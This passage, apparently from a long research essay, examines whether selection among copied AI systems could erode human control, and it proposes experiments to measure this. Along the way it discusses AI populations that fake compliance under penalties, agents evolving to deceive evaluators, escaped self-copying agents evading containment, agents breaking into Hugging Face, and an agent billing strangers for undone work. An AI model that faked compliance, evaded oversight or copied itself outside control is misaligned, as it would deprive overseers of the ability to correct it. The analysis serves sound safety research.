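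Rainey sees two ways to meet the condition. In the first, AI systems might reproduce and evolve on their own, then form lasting partnerships with people, as separate species do in symbiosis. The partners' interests could clash, so each would need ways to punish or leave a bad partner. In the second, children might inherit their parents' AI, as in Rainey's 2023 proposal, perhaps because the law required it. Selection would then be very slow. If a human generation lasts 25 years, a human-AI combination with a 5% advantage would take about 4,700 years to go from one in 10,000 to half the population.

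Businesses could do it faster if owners could copy them, as Patel imagines for firms staffed entirely by AI. In Rainey's version, a portable AI system holds the company's routines and knowledge, and each copy recruits new people. Markets would then favour the combinations of AI and people that most reliably produced descendants like themselves. Rainey expects such businesses to hire and keep people to the extent that those people follow the AI's routines.

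Competition among the parts can still undermine coordination. Suppose that 80% of the agents are cooperative in half of all firms, and only 20% are in the other half. The mostly cooperative firms leave an average of 1.5 copies each, and the others leave one. Copying raises the overall share of cooperative agents from 50% to 56%. If selfish agents gain more than six percentage points inside the firms in each generation, cooperation declines.

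Animals limit cheating among their cells by starting each body from a single cell, so nearly all its cells are close relatives. An AI-run firm started from one set of files would have a similar advantage. Cheats can even end up helping their group reproduce. Rainey describes laboratory populations of microbes in which mutants that exploited their group later founded new groups, much as eggs and sperm found new bodies.

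No business is yet known to reproduce this way, and Rainey calls the analysis of humans and AI speculative. But he shows that selection can create coordination under conditions nobody has to intend. The objection is right about systems that are copied separately, but it fails if whole organizations are copied and the copies compete.

Rainey's account also gives no reason to expect equal partners. In the merger that produced complex cells, one microbe gave rise to the nucleus, which controls the cell, and the other became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Selection on a combination of humans and AI would favour whichever part was better placed to control it, and having invented AI would not help humans.

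### Whether parasites spare their hosts

Selection might still limit the harm. Boudry writes that parasites "almost never kill off their host populations" and that viruses often become less lethal over time. If AI systems depended on people as parasites depend on hosts, systems that ruined people would also ruin themselves.

The usual theory measures a strain's success by how many new infections each infection causes. Suppose a mild strain infects one new host a week for ten weeks, which makes ten. A severe strain infects three a week but kills its host in two weeks, which makes six. A strain in between infects two a week for six weeks, which makes twelve, the most of the three. Selection therefore favours moderation only as far as it helps the strain to spread. When the myxoma virus reached Australia's wild rabbits in 1950, it killed over 99% of those it infected. Strains that killed more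 slowly soon took over, because mosquitoes had longer to pick them up, but they still killed most of the rabbits that had no resistance.

The survival of the host population isn't part of the calculation. Host populations usually survive because infected hosts meet fewer others as hosts become scarce. If meetings fall in proportion to host numbers, the strain that caused 12 new infections causes fewer than one once the host population falls below a twelfth of its original size. The strain then tends to die out before the hosts do.

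This protection fails if the parasite can live in a second species that tolerates it, or can survive outside its hosts. It also fails if the hosts still gather in one place when they are rare, or if there were so few of them to begin with that a bad year could wipe them out. A strain that spared the last few hosts would gain nothing if a harsher strain infected them first.

The chytrid fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* meets several of these conditions. It infects the skin of amphibians, through which they absorb water and salts, and can stop their hearts. Its spores swim, and some amphibians, such as the American bullfrog, often carry it without falling ill, so it persists in a stream after killing the vulnerable frogs there. In 2019, Ben Scheele and colleagues estimated in the journal *Science* that it had contributed to the decline of at least 501 amphibian species, 90 of them presumed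 extinct.

Max Lambert and colleagues replied in the same journal in 2020 that the data and methods behind that count were deficient, and that nobody yet knew which species the fungus had harmed or how many. Scheele's group stood by its figure. The exact number matters little here, because the two groups disagreed about the extent of the damage, not about whether the fungus can devastate a species. The fungus has not reliably grown milder, either. When some frogs in Panama began to recover, Jamie Voyles and colleagues found in 2018 that the fungus was as deadly as before, but the frogs' defences seemed to have improved.

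One fungus among a vast number of parasites does not refute Boudry, who said "almost never". His comparison holds as long as AI systems need people to build chips, pay bills and mend power lines, because a system that ruined people would lose its own support. The production web, however, is closer to the fungus. Its companies sell to one another, so they could keep growing as their human customers disappeared, just as the fungus lives on in bullfrogs.

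Even a parasite that keeps its host alive may leave the host little control. The barnacle *Sacculina* grows through the body of a crab and stops it from breeding. The crab can live for years afterwards, tending the barnacle's eggs as if they were its own.

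## The objection that humans would intervene

The argument's sixth premise is that humans do not reverse the effects of selection, and the natural objection is that they would. Unlike a crab parasitized by a barnacle, people can study what AI systems are doing to them and act on what they find. They can also prepare for a trait before it appears, whereas selection only multiplies what has already survived. They can change what the market rewards, for example by making suppliers pay for the damage their AI causes, and they can withdraw or retrain a system.

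A single recall can undo years of selection. Suppose a trait gives deployments a 5% advantage per generation, and the developer removes it from 90% of the deployments that have it. The ratio of deployments with the trait to those without it falls tenfold, and selection takes about 47 generations to restore it. At one generation every three months, that is almost 12 years, and the developer could repeat the recall at any time.

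The objection assumes that the developer knows about the trait and can reach the systems that have it. People have long tried to get rid of other things that copy themselves, and they have often lacked either the knowledge or the access.

### Smallpox and rinderpest

When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease was still infecting at least 10 million people a year. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The virus was an unusually easy target because it lived only in humans and gave nearly everyone it infected a distinctive rash. One dose of vaccine protected people for years. Health workers could stop the virus without vaccinating everybody. They went from village to village with pictures of the rash, asked who had seen it, and vaccinated the people around each case, so the virus ran out of new hosts.

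Rinderpest, a cattle plague that once caused famines, was harder to eradicate. A campaign in Africa from 1962 to 1976 almost eliminated it, but governments then cut back on vaccination. The virus had survived in a few remote areas, and in the early 1980s it spread across much of the continent again. The next campaign used a vaccine that kept for weeks without refrigeration, and trained herders to vaccinate their own and their neighbours' cattle. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and international agencies declared the disease eradicated in 2011. Boudry remarks that humans have eradicated only one infectious disease after centuries of effort, but rinderpest is a second if animal diseases count.

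### Resistant bacteria and computer worms

The record against antibiotic resistance is much worse. *Global burden of bacterial antimicrobial resistance 1990–2021* (Naghavi et al., 2024) estimates that resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021 and played some part in 4.71 million. It forecasts 1.91 million directly caused deaths a year by 2050. Direct deaths rose only slightly from an estimated 1.06 million in 1990, because vaccines, clean water and better care prevented many infections in young children. Resistance itself has continued to spread. The WHO reported in 2025 that resistance had risen in over 40% of the drug-bacterium combinations it had tracked since 2018. *Beyond antibiotics*, a 2026 review of possible new treatments, describes the worldwide burden as accelerating and warns that bacteria could evolve resistance to any of the alternatives.

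Even traces of a drug can favour resistance. *Consequences of benzalkonium chloride tolerance for selection dynamics and de novo resistance* notes that resistant bacteria can outcompete others at concentrations more than 230 times below the level that stops growth. Many resistant strains also stay resistant after the drug is gone, according to *Antibiotic resistance increases evolvability and maximizes opportunities across fitness landscapes*.

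Computer malware falls somewhere in between. The Conficker worm appeared in November 2008, a month after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, and still infected millions of machines. An alliance of companies and researchers cut it off from most of its sources of instructions, so it never did the damage they had feared, but it was still on hundreds of thousands of machines a decade later. In May 2017, two months after Microsoft patched the flaw it used, the WannaCry worm reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments. A researcher halted most of its spread within hours by registering a web address that the worm checked before running.

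A reader commenting on Boudry's Substack calls malware a decades-long natural experiment in self-propagating software and stresses that civilization has not come close to collapse. But most malware doesn't change unless a person rewrites it, so the experiment has mainly tested defenses against human programmers rather than evolution.

### Where replicators survive

Smallpox had no reservoir in animals or healthy carriers, which helped people eradicate it. Resistant bacteria live in healthy people's guts, in farm animals and in sewage, where doctors don't look for or treat them. How completely an AI system can be withdrawn depends on who holds its weights. A company that runs a model only on its own computers can withdraw it everywhere on the same day, but it cannot recall weights it has published, or adapters and prompts that have already spread to other models.

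How quickly people notice a problem matters just as much. Neighbours could see a smallpox rash, whereas a person can carry resistant bacteria for months without symptoms. AI developers have detected some serious problems late. According to the blogger thezvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. That failure ended in an obvious incident, but a company that gradually stops overruling its AI may never have an incident that alerts people to the problem.

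The people who had to act against rinderpest often stood to benefit themselves. A herder who vaccinated his cattle protected his own income. But a doctor who withholds an antibiotic protects mostly strangers, while the patient bears the risk. The owner of a computer that is spreading a worm may see no reason to repair it, because it still works. The freight company that keeps its human checks is in a position similar to the doctor's, since it pays for a benefit that mostly goes to others.

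A visible fault in a model that one company hosts is about as easy to eliminate as smallpox was, so the objection to the sixth premise is very strong in that case. A slow loss of human control across thousands of companies is more like antibiotic resistance. The loss has no obvious symptom, it could continue in many places after one company had dealt with it, and each company would find it cheaper to let others act.

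### Whether containment has to be perfect

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that trying to control evolving AI may make it harder to control. Imperfect controls leave behind the systems best at evading them, just as antibiotics leave behind resistant bacteria. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they recommend central human control of AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete".

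The first part of the argument is sound, but defenders don't have to be perfect to eradicate the agents. Suppose 1,000 escaped agents each try to make three copies per generation. If defenders destroy 80% of the copies, each agent leaves 0.6 successors on average, and the population dies out after making about 1,500 more surviving copies. If one surviving copy in a million has a change that makes it resistant to the defence, the chance that a resistant copy appears before the population dies out is about 0.15%. If defenders destroy only 60% of the copies, each agent leaves 1.2 successors on average and the population grows. After 28 generations it has made nearly a million surviving copies, so a resistant one has probably appeared. Defenders might destroy only 40% of the resistant agent's copies, in which case its descendants would nearly double in number every generation.

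Both defences are imperfect, but only the weaker one is likely to select for variants that can survive it. Biologists call it "evolutionary rescue" when a shrinking population adapts in time to survive. This is more likely when the population starts large and declines slowly, which is a reason to intervene early and forcefully. The smallpox campaign missed many cases, but it prevented enough infections that each case led, on average, to fewer than one new case.

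Defenders can also make escape harder by using several measures that fail for different reasons. If one agent in a million can get past each of two measures, and the two abilities are unrelated, only one in a trillion can get past both. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for this reason. *Coexist or eliminate?* applies the same reasoning to antibodies that disarm gut bacteria without killing them. The bacteria would need several changes at once to escape, and the gentler pressure might also slow the evolution of resistance, although bacteria still have ways to evade the antibodies. The benefit disappears if the measures share a weakness, as two AI monitors built on the same model might.

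Boudry accepts that escaped AI would probably be very hard to eliminate and that attempts to eliminate it would favour the hardiest strains. But he expects a lasting contest like the one with malware, in which attackers gain a temporary advantage and defenders catch up long before every machine is infected. He thinks this contest would become an existential threat only if an escaped AI could improve itself so fast that it won before anyone responded, which he considers very implausible. A commenter on his essay adds that feral dogs keep many of the traits bred into their ancestors, so escaped AI might stay fairly docile for some time.

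The record on antibiotics fits Boudry's description. Resistance kills more than a million people a year, and doctors have neither beaten it nor lost the ability to fight it. But in a lasting contest, humans stay in control only if they can keep fighting back. Unlike bacteria, AI systems can make a hospital cheaper to run, and the people who would have to restrain these systems may be the people who profit from them. Humans may also rely on AI systems for defense, in which case the outcome depends on whether those systems remain under human control.

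### Penalties that favour faking

Humans still decide which AI systems companies deploy, so they can punish bad behaviour without having to track down the systems responsible. Lo and Zhao examine what such penalties select for, using a simpler version of their model without shared failures or rewards. In this version, humans judge every instance and reduce the number of successors for any they judge unhelpful. They are wrong 10% of the time, in both directions. Truly complying reduces an instance's successors by 10%. Only appearing to comply reduces them by 15%, and copying itself outside human control reduces them by 20%, but humans never penalise either of these.

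The figures below show how fast each type multiplies, as a percentage of the rate an instance could achieve if it helped nobody and escaped all penalties.

| Share of successors the penalty removes | Openly unhelpful | Truly compliant | Apparently compliant | Outside control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91.0 | 89.1 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| 30% | 73.0 | 87.3 | 85.0 | 80.0 |
| 90% | 19.0 | 81.9 | 85.0 | 80.0 |

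True compliance wins only when the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of an instance's successors. Below that range, instances do better by accepting the penalty than by helping. Above it, compliant instances lose so many successors to wrongful penalties that faking becomes the better strategy. A population of fakers would look well behaved until the controls ended. People would then discover that its compliance had been fake all along, even though no instance had planned to deceive them.

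The exact limits depend on invented numbers, but the formula shows which numbers matter. If humans judge wrongly only 5% of the time, the upper limit disappears, and any penalty above about 11% favours true compliance. No penalty works if they judge wrongly 30% of the time, or if faking is a smaller handicap than complying. In this model, then, more accurate judgement helps more than harsher punishment. The assumption that fakers always go undetected is pessimistic, since a better test would presumably catch some.

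### Who would do the rewarding

In Lo and Zhao's main model, selection can favour helpful AI because humans restore helpful systems after a shared failure. Identifying those systems takes time and money, so Lo and Zhao let people differ too. Careful people spend that time and money judging AI systems, while others restore systems at random. If everyone benefits equally from the resulting good behaviour, the careful people are worse off by what they spent, and selection among humans eliminates them. Judging AI is then a public good, something that benefits even people who don't contribute to it.

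The decline can have a sudden effect on AI. In the earlier example, with a 5% chance of shared failure, a 10% cost of helping and no self-repair, suppose that careful people never make mistakes. If everyone is careful, selection favours helping half the time. This falls to about 38% of the time if 80% of people are careful, and about 18% if 60% are. Just below 49%, it reaches zero, and the people who are still careful make the effort without getting selection to favour helping.

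Careful people can survive in the model if they keep some of the benefit for themselves, for instance because the systems they reward serve them better. Even then, enough people have to be careful at the start, because a careful minority gets no good behaviour in return.

Evolution would take many generations to remove a habit of carefulness from humans, but people can drop the habit much faster by copying careless neighbours. They can also avoid the problem altogether by paying for protection collectively. Taxpayers fund drug regulators and air accident investigators, so passengers don't have to inspect aircraft themselves. Governments paid to eradicate smallpox, even though no country could keep the benefits to itself. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that real institutions are more complicated than their two types of human. Their result is best read as a warning against relying on individual customers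 to reward good AI.

### The return of GPT-4o

Competition might stop even well-funded institutions from acting. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow AI development deliberately. Two recent decisions by AI companies show how strong that pressure is.

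OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT the same day. Many users had grown attached to the older model's warm manner, and they protested so loudly that within about a day the company promised to bring it back for paying customers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. That was a very large number of people, and some of them protested again, without success.

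GPT-4o's manner made the model harder to remove, because users who liked it defended the model against its owner. Nothing suggests that GPT-4o arranged this. Blind selection can work this way, since customers who each want to keep a pleasant product may together keep one that is bad for some of them.

But OpenAI never lost the ability to withdraw the model. It reversed its decision because customers were unhappy and keeping GPT-4o was affordable. In April 2025, when an update made the same model flatter users excessively, the company had an earlier version available and restored it within days. The final retirement was also easy because nearly everyone had already moved to newer models. Withdrawing a model would be harder if most customers still preferred it, it earned much of the company's income, and it had no adequate replacement.

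### Anthropic's training delay

In the second case, Anthropic made a sacrifice that no customer had asked for. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next frontier model. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay was at least six weeks and that the company moved more than 100 technical staff to safety-related projects. No incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the delay is very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

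Competition evidently leaves a company some room to act alone, and Amodei thinks it can even help. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy a safety practice once job candidates start choosing employers because of it. He gives no figures for this effect and accepts that the race to the bottom is also very real.

However, the delay probably gains very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a six-week postponement and estimated that dangerous capabilities would arrive a median of only two to three days later, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The gain is small because the company's other research continues during the postponement.

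Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that this wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by 37 days, and that the 60-day wait Amodei proposes for the whole industry would delay it by about four months. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei had hoped to gain a year or two. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and thinks the proposals amount to barely touching the brake.

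These estimates concern how soon AI becomes dangerous, not how fast an influence-gaining trait spreads. The delay may matter even less to that spread, because it affected a model that did not exist yet while Anthropic's existing models remained on sale. If companies hand decisions to AI through systems they already use, postponing the next model won't make them take those decisions back.

Neither company had to decide whether to remove a profitable system that people depend on, which is the choice the sixth premise is about. The two cases also do not show what governments could do. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require American companies to slow down, with little preparation. Such a rule would not bind foreign companies, which is one reason Amodei gives for thinking a complete pause is infeasible.

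### When going back costs too much

The more work people hand over to AI, the more output they lose by taking it back, and the loss can grow much faster than the amount of work. Suppose an AI-run supplier does 20% of a hospital group's work, and the group could restore human staff in three months. If it switched the supplier off, the group would lose 20% of its output for a quarter of a year, or 5% of a year's output. Some years later the supplier does 80% of the work, and replacing it would take two years because the group would have to train people from scratch. The group would now lose 160% of a year's output, 32 times as much as before, although the supplier's share of the work has only quadrupled.

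If keeping the supplier does harm equal to 5% of a year's output every year, the benefit of removing it early makes up for the loss from removal in one year. If it is removed late, that takes 32 years, and few managers would try. Patients might also die in the meantime, which makes the later decision even harder.

The hospital group could reduce the cost by replacing the supplier in stages while continuing to operate. It could also switch to another AI supplier, much as most ChatGPT users moved to newer models before OpenAI retired GPT-4o. Switching keeps humans in control as long as they can choose a system without the fault that concerns them. If every supplier's system has that fault, only people can take over the work. Even ordinary software, which has no influence over the decision to replace it, can be very hard to leave. In 2024 the IRS was still keeping taxpayers' accounts on a system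 from the 1960s that it had spent decades trying to replace.

The best time to act is therefore early, when evidence of harm is weakest. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows what needs changing. Müller and colleagues conclude that governments should not wait for the threat from evolvable AI to become obvious, since the possible harm includes the collapse of society. Boudry replies that precaution can also do harm, and blames opposition to nuclear power for tens of thousands of deaths from fossil-fuel air pollution. He still supports their proposed ban on releasing self-replicating agents, which would disrupt little because few businesses need such agents. The dispute is harder to settle for AI-run suppliers, because refusing to use them early on means giving up real benefits for an uncertain gain.

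Waiting for clear evidence also assumes that institutions can respond once they have it. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares governments to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If legislation takes three years and companies come to depend on AI in two, the law will pass after intervening has become harder.

People could keep reversal practical by staying able to work without AI, but they have less reason to do so as AI becomes more reliable. In another of Lo and Zhao's models, independence puts people at a 30% disadvantage in normal times but protects them when AI fails. Selection favours a level of independence equal to the chance of a failure in a human generation divided by this disadvantage, so a 6% chance leads to 20% independence. Suppose also that fully independent humans could impose a 50% penalty on AI systems that misbehave,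 and that the possible penalty shrinks in proportion to independence. At 20% independence, the penalty is only 10%, too weak to favour compliance if complying puts an AI system at a 20% disadvantage. Failures would have to be about twice as common, at just over 12%, for people to keep enough independence to enforce their rules.

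## Observations and experiments that would settle the question

Much of the dispute depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Lo and Zhao calculate how much independence people would keep at a given rate of AI failure, but the actual rate is unknown. No one knows how much human supervision slows a firm down, or how many extra copies an agent leaves by being hard to replace. Still, each of the six premises corresponds to something researchers could measure. In this table, "carriers" are systems with the influence-gaining trait under study.

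| Premise | Quantity | Possible source | Supporting result | Contrary result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI systems have heritable differences | Copying fidelity: how much of a parent's difference from the average its copies keep | The same behavioural test on parents and descendants | Copies keep 90% or more | Copies keep less than half |
| 2. Nobody steers the selection | Share of copying decisions that people make knowing about the trait, and how often they refuse | Renewal and purchasing records | Informed refusals are too rare to cancel the carriers' advantage | Informed refusals cancel it |
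| 3. Selection favours influence-gaining traits | Extra copies that carriers leave, compared with similar systems | Deployment records and behavioural tests | Carriers leave more copies in several markets | Carriers leave no more, or fewer |
| 4. It works fast enough | Time for the ratio of carriers to others to double | Dated records of copying, recalls and new rules | The ratio doubles before people respond | People respond well before it doubles |
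| 5. The effects add up | Share of budget, hiring and other major decisions that people still make | Repeated audits of unconnected organizations | The share falls in many sectors, and losses in one lead to losses in others | Losses stay local, or people regain ground elsewhere |
| 6. Humans do not reverse it | Cost and success rate of withdrawing a system | Recall records and shutdown drills | Costs keep rising and organizations give up | Organizations keep withdrawing systems at a bearable cost |

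Copying fidelity is probably the easiest of these to measure. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) studied tiny language models that write out the program and training data for their own offspring. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 offspring were exact copies. Every copying error in that lineage was fatal. But when Hintze added comments that the program never ran, a harmless misspelling in one comment passed to all 20 of the mutant's offspring.

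To test the sixth premise, an organization could work without its AI supplier for one week each year and record how much its work suffered. Rana and Singh also call for shutdown tests, but theirs would test whether an agent accepts being switched off, not whether its users can manage without it.

### Separating selection from retraining

Researchers must decide what counts as an individual before they can apply the Price equation to real systems. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes whole trained models and lines of such models. On this view, changes to the weights during a training run are development, like an animal's growth, and selection happens only later, when finished models are copied or abandoned.

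Researchers then need a behavioural test for the trait. They might ask each agent to hand its work to a rival system and score how much of it the rival can use. They would give the same test to parents and copies and would count how many copies each parent produced in, say, three months.

Suppose 100 of 400 agents are hard to replace at the start and 200 of 500 at the end, a rise from 25% to 40%. If each hard-to-replace agent left two copies and each of the others left one, selection explains the whole rise. If both kinds left 1.25 copies on average, but retraining gave the trait to 75 copies of easily replaced agents, retraining explains the whole rise. Selection and retraining can also cancel out. If each hard-to-replace agent leaves two copies but retraining removes the trait from 75 of those 200 copies, the share stays at 25%. A market survey would show no change, but the share would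 rise to 40% in the next generation if the developer stopped retraining.

Carriers may also leave more copies for reasons unrelated to the trait. A company with a large sales force might spread its agents widely, and those agents might happen to be hard to replace. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) applies the equation again within each group of a population. Researchers could use this method to separate differences between model families from differences within them. Differences within a family are better evidence, because its members share a base model. A supplier could get better evidence still by giving a random half of new customers an easy way to export their records and comparing the two halves' renewal rates.

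Missing generations would distort the results. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* assumes that researchers have every intermediate model. If some are missing, selection among them looks like retraining, because researchers see only the difference between an ancestor and its surviving descendants.

### Who decides what gets copied

A copying decision is any choice that gives a system another successor or keeps it in use, such as starting a new instance, renewing a contract or picking a base model to fine-tune. For each decision, researchers would record whether a person made it, whether that person knew about the trait, and whether the trait affected the choice. A manager who avoids hard-to-replace agents so that her own firm can change suppliers is steering against them, even if she isn't thinking about humanity's future.

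Suppose companies decide 1,000 times whether to renew or copy such agents. Software makes 300 of these decisions, and people make the other 700. People know that the agents are hard to replace in only 200 decisions (20% of the total), and they refuse for that reason in 70 (7% of the total).

Whether 7% is enough depends on the trait's advantage. A 5% advantage disappears if people refuse about 4.8% of the copies that carriers would otherwise leave, whereas a 50% advantage disappears only if they refuse a third. So a fairly small number of informed buyers could keep a weakly favoured trait from spreading even though four fifths of the decisions were blind to it. This supports Boudry's argument that many separate choosers can act as breeders, at least when the advantage is small.

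Researchers could show buyers pairs of offers that differ only in how easily the buyer could leave, and see how often this changes their choice. Interviewing buyers afterwards would be unreliable, since people tend to find good reasons for what they have already done.

### Whether lightly supervised firms last longer

If human supervision puts AI-run firms at a competitive disadvantage, firms with less supervision should survive longer. To test this, researchers could start firms in pairs, with the same model, money and line of business, and choose at random which one gets closer supervision. In one firm a person might approve every payment above $50, and in the other only payments above $5,000. Without random assignment, owners would probably relax their supervision of firms that were already doing well, and light supervision would then look like the cause of success. All the firms would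 also need to close under the same condition, such as running out of money, because an attentive owner may close a hopeless business sooner.

The trial would need roughly 900 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 80% of the closely supervised firms and 85% of the others lasted a year. The lower figure is about the one-year survival rate for new American business sites. Researchers should also count how many new firms each firm gives rise to, since a firm that survives without being copied does not spread its habits.

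Existing trials are tiny. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes one by the research company Andon Labs, in which three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. Andon Labs also let an agent manage a Stockholm café with human staff. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in its first month or so, the café spent over $16,000 of a $21,000 budget, including on 3,000 rubber gloves, and took in $5,700 in sales.

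Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, keeps more human control over its agents, which run three small digital businesses it bought. A human owner approves the most important decisions. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business had more than doubled its monthly revenue, another's revenue was slightly below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to judge. These results don't show that supervision helps, because Skyfall's businesses were already operating when it bought them, whereas Andon Labs' agents started from nothing.

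Even if an experiment showed a clear survival advantage, researchers would still need to find out what caused it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a 72-hour trial in which no model earned any revenue, but one billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. If the strangers had paid, the survival figures would not have distinguished the fraud from good management.

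### Agents copied with and without human evaluators

Real firms succeed or fail slowly, so researchers could learn faster from a contained experiment. The arithmetic market of Pilgrim and colleagues is a good starting point because its code and data are public. In the new version, agents would keep accounts for simulated customers who could switch suppliers with some difficulty. Each run would start with 200 agents using the same model, 20 of them instructed to store records in a format no other system can read.

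After each round, a new generation would replace the old one. The first arm would automatically copy agents in proportion to their revenue. The second would use the same rule, but human evaluators would inspect a random tenth of the agents and could stop any of those from being copied. The third would copy agents at random, to show what happens without selection.

The population has to be large because luck can outweigh a small advantage. By a standard formula from population genetics, a trait that starts in 10% of agents and has a 5% advantage eventually takes over about 86% of the time in a population of 200. In a population of 20, the size that Pilgrim and colleagues used, it takes over only 21% of the time, compared with 10% for a trait with no advantage. Without luck, the advantageous trait would reach half the population after about 45 generations, so 100 generations should be enough.

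Evaluators who see a tenth of the agents could cancel a trait's 5% advantage by rejecting nearly half of the carriers they inspect. Ten runs would require 20,000 inspections, or about 3,300 hours at ten minutes each. For longer runs, researchers could simulate the choosers. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), simulated users copied the AI choices of more successful peers for 2,000 generations, in 100 runs of each setting. Because such users respond only to success, they could stand in for buyers who know nothing about the trait.

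The researchers should repeat the experiment, measuring success by hours of use instead of revenue, because the measure can determine which agents spread. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89 per business, but sold nothing. Anthropic's model made 11 sales and lost about $203 per business. Copying agents by profit would therefore have favoured those that did least, while Anthropic's would have been favoured if sales were the measure.

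Boudry and Friederich's view implies that the evaluators should keep the trait rare. But if evaluators decide how many copies each agent leaves, Harris predicts that agents may evolve to deceive them. Researchers would therefore need to test for deception separately and keep the results from affecting the copying.

The main confound is behaviour already present in the base model. Agents might lock customers in from the start, even without the instruction, much as the agents in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* reproduced without being told to. The model that rewrites their prompts might also keep adding such instructions. Researchers should test every agent before the first generation, compare the results with those from random copying, and repeat the experiment on several base models. They could also run the evolved prompts on a model not used in the experiment.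 If that model shows the behaviour with the evolved prompts but not with the original ones, the inherited text is responsible.

### Removing a trait to see whether it returns

The second experiment would begin with populations in which the trait had become common. Researchers would remove it from every prompt they could find, check the result with a new test, and divide each population into three parts. They would copy one part by revenue, as before, and another at random. They would also copy the third by revenue, but make switching suppliers effortless so that being hard to replace no longer increased revenue.

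If the trait returned only in the first part, selection would be the likely cause. If it returned equally fast in all three, the base model or the rewriting would be producing it. Researchers could also predict the speed of the return from the advantage they measured in the first experiment, and a return at that speed would be much better evidence of selection than a return alone. For example, if 1% of agents still have the trait after the removal and it gives them a 10% advantage, half the population should have it again after about 48 generations.

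If the trait didn't return within 100 generations, that would be weaker evidence against selection, because helpful behaviour typically took 600 generations or more to erode fully in Lo and Zhao's simulations. The researchers should therefore keep counting the copies that carriers leave, as these counts may reveal a small advantage before the trait becomes common.

Both experiments would breed agents for traits that might do harm elsewhere, so they need strict containment. Hintze's replicators had no network access, could not start other processes and could write only to their own directories.

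### Telling selection from strategy

A trait may spread because the agents worked out what would get them copied. One way to rule this out is to study systems too simple to plan. The small models that Hintze evolved had at most about 1.2 million parameters and did little but reproduce their own description, yet they inherited variation and improved under selection. The parasites in Tierra likewise exploited their neighbours without foresight. There is still no comparable case in which people lose some control. To look for one, researchers could vary the settings of a simple subscription script, copy the versions that kept the most customers, and see whether the surviving versions were those that made cancelling hardest.

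Capable agents need a different test, in which researchers vary what the agents can foresee. They could tell the agents in half the populations how the copying works and leave the other half ignorant, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with all of theirs. If the trait spreads equally fast in both groups, foresight adds nothing to its spread. If it spreads only in the informed group, strategy is the better explanation. Researchers could also announce that hard-to-replace agents will leave fewer copies from generation 50 onward. Agents that plan can drop the trait before then, whereas blind selection cannot reduce it until the new rule has changed which agents get copied.

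Researchers could test whether selection produces agents that plan by saving agents from the first, fiftieth and hundredth generations and giving them all the same information. If only the later agents exploit it, planning has probably evolved. But an agent that recognizes the test could pretend not to understand the information, so results from simple systems will be easier to trust.

### Who holds the data

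The most useful public records are on Hugging Face. The open dataset from Laufer and colleagues includes download counts and, from March 2022, reliable creation dates, so researchers could already use it to look for selection on licences. To study an influence-gaining trait, they would have to run the models and test their behaviour.

Records of commercial deployments are mostly private. AI companies know which models their customers use and when customers leave, and the customers know who approved each renewal. No public dataset appears to connect an agent's behaviour to the number of copies it left and people's reasons for copying it. The lineage records that Rana and Singh propose would help fill this gap, especially if developers also recorded who approved each copy and what that person knew. Records of AI-run firms and their successors may not exist yet.

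### Results that would change minds

Boudry says a Darwinian case would require deceptive agents to outcompete honest ones over many generations, with deceptiveness both heritable and advantageous in the real environment. He adds in *What Does AI Want?* that a system's future copies must depend on how well it deceives. Applying the Price measurement to company records could test all of these conditions.

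Boudry and Friederich already accept that AI reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, so a trait that spread only in the arm without evaluators would do little to change their view. They should be more troubled if an influence-gaining trait spreads despite evaluators who are trying to stop it, especially if AI systems with the trait in real markets also leave more copies than their close relatives after developers have retrained them.

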